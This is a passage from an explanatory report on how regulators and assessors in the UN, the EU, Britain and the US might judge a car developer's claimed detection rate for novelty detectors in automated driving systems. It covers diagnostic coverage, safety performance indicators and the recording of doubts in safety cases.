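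The phrase "relevant scenarios" fits known scenarios best, because an authority can check whether the manufacturer has covered a list of them. The word "lifetime" is the main basis for covering unknown scenarios. The manufacturer must have a safety management system (company procedures for finding and controlling risks) and keep it running after approval.

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted similar rules for the rest of the world on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two texts with largely the same technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, such as Japan and the EU members. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each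 country decides whether to turn it into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force in late 2026 and can't take effect before late January 2027. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and countries then have six months to object. UN News (2026) had reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in roughly a month.

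Both texts require the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type-approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case under Regulation 185, while the global technical regulation leaves this to a designated assessor, depending on the country. The reviewer also audits whether the manufacturer's scenario analysis covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. Unknown unknowns are hard to include in such an audit, because an auditor can only ask about conditions that someone has already foreseen.

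A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the texts rely more on the safety case, the safety management system and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that manufacturers have no single performance figure to meet. A manufacturer can therefore include a detection rate as evidence, but no particular rate guarantees approval.

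The treatment of a detector's performance claims depends largely on how each authority reads the rules. In September 2026, the UK reported that Regulation 185 lacks provisions for assessing some of its requirements, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A draft guidance document is meant to help but adds no obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A July proposal for this guidance would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same detector. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, so approval by the more lenient authority could give access to all their markets.

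Another open question is whether authorities must re-approve updated models. In October, the Netherlands proposed that manufacturers run an "AI management system" to govern how they collect data, change models and monitor them. One stated advantage is that updated models would not need new approval. This conflicts with the re-approval rule that Abbaspour and colleagues describe in ISO/PAS 8800. If the proposal is adopted, manufacturers' own procedures would have to ensure that the detector is retested after every retraining.

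### Britain's careful and competent driver

In Great Britain, the Secretary of State for Transport will decide whether a car can drive itself safely and legally. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft Statement of Safety Principles meant to guide this decision. The standard is again a careful and competent human driver. The government considers this a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, and the authorisation scheme should start in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

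The ninth of the ten principles is the most relevant to novelty detectors. Under this principle, a self-driving car should recognise its limits, including limits to what its driving system can do, and have a suitable response when it is at risk of exceeding them. A novelty detector with a fallback is one way to do this, but a GPS check or a rain sensor also detects a limit. The principle doesn't specify how well a car has to recognise limits its developer doesn't know about.

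The government decided against a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Proving such a result would take far more driving than British trials can provide in the near future. Collision statistics also become available only after the cars are on the road, too late to inform the decision to authorise them.

The government wants to know how often the car will cause harm. A developer can measure a detection rate before authorisation, but that rate alone can't show this.

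ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. ITS UK represents the transport technology industry, whose members would have to produce the evidence. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at Stewarts, object that the principles don't expressly address data collection or monitoring. The draft does require the Secretary of State to monitor the whole fleet and publish a yearly report, and the government plans to cover data from developers in separate rules. Until those rules exist, it is unclear whether a British developer will have to look for novelties that its detector missed.

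### American practice

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes mainly when it finds a defect, as in the Waymo recalls. Manufacturers don't need a federal assessor to accept a safety case before their cars carry passengers. States can impose their own conditions, and these can be severe, as with California's ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways.

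NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and opened a public comment period on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety case, testing methods and data monitoring among the possible chapters. NHTSA also published the draft global technical regulation for comment in January. Neither step requires an American developer to justify a detection rate. A developer can hire an assessor to check its safety case against UL 4600, either by choice or because an insurer or business partner requires it.

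*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses "certification" in a broad sense that doesn't necessarily involve an outside authority. Readers who see a detector described as "certified" should therefore ask who certified it and against which document.

### What the assessors have published

Some approval authorities have explained how they want to judge driving behaviour. The UK government reports that Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency and its driving test agency have adapted the framework driving examiners use into a set of skills for automated cars. The Dutch authority RDW is considering a similar approach for cars that keep themselves in lane. Its model of a careful and competent driver is someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

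An examiner can see whether a car detects a cyclist and leaves enough room. But a driving test contains few surprises, and the examiner has already anticipated any that they arrange.

The TÜV Association, which represents the German testing companies, and OICA, the international association of car makers, provide the secretariat for a series of UN workshops on applying the UN rules, which began on 15 October 2026. The published summaries of the first meeting cover only organisation and contain no position on novelty detectors or detection rates. Approval files are generally confidential, so outsiders can't check how an authority or a TÜV company weighed a particular detector's results, and developers can't rely on earlier decisions as precedent.

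### Diagnostic coverage

Car engineers are used to giving monitors numerical credit. In ISO 26262, diagnostic coverage is the share of a hardware part's failures, weighted by how often they happen, that a monitor detects or controls. If failure mode i happens at a rate λᵢ and the monitor catches a share cᵢ of such failures, the coverage is

(λ₁c₁ + … + λₙcₙ) / (λ₁ + … + λₙ).

Suppose a memory chip has 100 failures per billion hours. In 60 of them a bit gets stuck, and the monitor catches 99% of these. In the other 40 the chip reads from the wrong address, and the monitor catches 90%. The coverage, or share of all failures caught, is (59.4 + 36) / 100, or 95.4%, which leaves 4.6 undetected failures per billion hours. In ISO 26262, coverage of 60% is low, 90% is medium and 99% is high.

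A developer might be tempted to treat a novelty detector that flagged 95% of its test pictures in the same way, because both figures are percentages from a test of a monitor. The developer would then multiply the rate of novel hazards by 5% to get the remaining risk.

The hardware calculation works because engineers can list the ways a chip fails. They know the failure rates from field data and handbooks, and they can inject each fault, for instance by forcing a bit to stay at zero, and check whether the monitor reacts. The list may be incomplete, but a memory cell can fail in only a few ways, and the industry has decades of experience with them.

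Nobody has a complete list of novel road scenes or knows how often each one occurs, and testers cannot inject a scene that nobody has thought of. Leaving one entry off such a list can greatly change the calculated coverage. For example, if the chip had another failure mode that occurred 100 times per billion hours and the monitor never caught it, the monitor's coverage would be 47.7%.

Scholz and colleagues note that ISO 26262 sets failure rate limits and coverage metrics for hardware, but prescribes development and verification methods for software. Machine learning is even less like hardware. Delseny and colleagues point out that data determine what a learned component does, rather than instructions as in conventional software. A fault can therefore be something missing from millions of images, which engineers can't inject as they would a stuck bit in hardware.

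Even where engineers can inject disturbances, the share detected isn't always a measure of safety, because it counts harmless misses together with dangerous ones. In the motor control experiment by Scholz and colleagues, none of the four detectors caught inputs that briefly dropped to zero, froze or jumped. These disturbances affected only about 1% of the data, and the network still estimated the rotor's position well enough, so the misses were acceptable. A constant bias in the inputs could make the network's estimates unacceptable, and even the best detector performed inadequately on it.

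The analogy holds for detecting hardware faults, such as a dead camera, a frozen image or a row of faulty pixels. The developer can inject these faults and measure how often the detector responds. The result can support a claim of diagnostic coverage for those faults, but not for unfamiliar objects such as turbine blades.

### Questions for a claim of 95%

The table shows how an assessor might question the developer who cites a 95% detection rate.

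| Question | The developer's answer | What the assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which novelties were in the test? | 200 pictures of things like carriages and sofas | A random sample of what the cars meet |
| Who chose them? | The engineers who built the detector | Testers who had no part in the design |
| What was the threshold? | The one that flags 5% of familiar images | The detection rate at the threshold used in the car |
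| Which software was it? | The version from last spring | The same test on the version for release |
| What does the car do after an alarm? | It slows down | Tests of the alarm and the fallback together, including in bad conditions |
| What result would refute the claim? | None has been set | A result, fixed in advance, at which the developer withdraws the claim |

The developer wants to claim that the detector will flag most of the novel things its cars meet in future. That claim could turn out to be false, so the developer should state what would count against it. The narrower statement that the detector flagged 190 of 200 pictures is about a past test, so nothing that happens on the road can refute it.

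In the earlier random sample of fleet recordings, the detector flagged 70 of 100 novel encounters. Suppose the developer claims a detection rate of at least 60% and promises to withdraw the claim if the detector flags 51 or fewer of the next 100. If the true rate is exactly 60%, the claim is correct, and the developer has about a 4% chance of having to withdraw it. If the true rate is 40%, that chance is about 99%.

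The assessor can check the new claim only if it specifies the source of the encounters, the software version and the period. The assessor can also ask to see the missed encounters. If 25 of the 30 are floods, the detector has a specific weakness, and the developer now has a known danger to fix.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 has a way to keep checking a safety case after release. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold that is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to correct the car or the argument. For a novelty detector, a developer might use these indicators:

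- hazardous encounters without an alarm, per million kilometres
- unnecessary fallbacks per 1,000 hours of driving
- the share of justified alarms after which the car reached a safe state in time
- the number of days until an engineer has reviewed an alarm

The alarm log doesn't contain events the detector missed, so the developer has to look for them in accident reports, complaints and a random sample of drives without alarms.

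Suppose the safety case claims at most one such event per million kilometres. A car fleet that only just meets this limit will average three events over 3 million kilometres, with only a 3% chance of seven or more. Seven events are therefore strong evidence against the claim. The first event doesn't refute the claimed rate, but the developer should investigate it immediately because it may reveal a danger that will recur.

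In October 2026, the European Commission presented the UN working group with research on leading indicators, which can warn of trouble before anyone gets hurt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the research used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and the time to collision reached 0.832. Neither measure depends on a novelty detector, so they would show that a fleet was following other cars more and more closely even if its detectors raised no alarms. However, the recordings come from a study of human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways. For example, an automated car could drive into a flooded lane while keeping a safe distance from the traffic ahead.

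Indicators let an assessor accept a detector without believing any particular detection rate. The assessor checks that the developer will notice poor performance and has committed to a response. This doesn't protect the first people who encounter a danger the detector misses, so the rest of the safety case still has to justify putting the cars on the road.

### Recording doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and judging safety cases, from 2020 onwards. One of its main ideas is that a safety case should contain the reasons to doubt it, which they call defeaters. The developer or assessor attaches each defeater to the claim it threatens, and it stays there until somebody refutes it, changes the claim or accepts it as a residual doubt.

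A developer might claim that its car responds safely to unfamiliar objects. One defeater is that the test contained only objects on the engineers' list. The developer can answer it with a random sample of recordings, but the recordings come from summer and the cars will also drive in winter, which raises another doubt. The developer might then restrict the service to the conditions in the sample. Otherwise, the doubt remains in the safety case, and a named person has to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

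Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. Suppose an assessor thinks that a detector that is good at catching unlisted objects has an 80% chance of reaching 95% on the engineers' pictures, and that a bad one still has a 60% chance because those pictures are easy. Reaching 95% is then only weak evidence that the detector is good, because an assessor who was 50% confident beforehand should become 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%, confident.

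This gives the assessor another way to accept a detector without relying on its detection rate. The developer presents the detector as an additional protection, lists the doubts about it, and shows that the safety target is met even if it never catches anything. Kläs and colleagues treat learned detectors similarly. This approach doesn't work if the target can be met only with the detector's help, because doubts about the detection rate then extend to the whole safety case.

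### Should detectors be compulsory?

The case for making detectors compulsory is strongest for driverless cars, because they have no driver to notice that something is wrong. Koopman's heavy tail suggests that cars will keep encountering unexpected situations however long the developer tests them. If detectors are optional, a company may leave them out or make them very insensitive, since passengers notice every unnecessary stop but not the accidents that an alarm prevented. A compulsory detector would also produce records that investigators could use after a crash. These would be particularly useful for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Japan told the UN working group in October that the decisions of these systems are hard to trace and reproduce.

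One objection to a rule on detectors is that regulators should require a result rather than a particular technology. A car might handle unfamiliar objects safely by avoiding anything solid, without a separate detector. The draft mandate for the next phase of the UN work requires proposals, due by January 2029, to be performance based and technology neutral.

A more serious worry is that developers would use the detector as an excuse to test less. Suppose a car may have at most one hazardous event per million kilometres. By the rule of three, the developer has to show 3 million kilometres without one. If the developer may claim that the detector prevents 95% of these events, the car without the detector could have 20 per million kilometres, and 150,000 kilometres without an event would be enough. But if the detector catches only 30%, a car that just meets this relaxed limit will have 14 hazardous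 events per million kilometres, even if every alarm leads to a safe stop.

If the rules set a minimum detection rate, companies would have a reason to fill their tests with objects that are easy to detect, and an authority that checked only the percentage wouldn't notice.

Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring cars to recognise and record situations they can't handle, while giving no numerical credit for a detector's test results. The developer would drive the full 3 million kilometres with the detector and the fallback switched on and count the hazardous events that still happen. Only a good detector would make this test easier to pass, and nobody would have to estimate its detection rate. The test would cost far more than one with 200 pictures, and the developer would have to justify reusing the result after each major software update.
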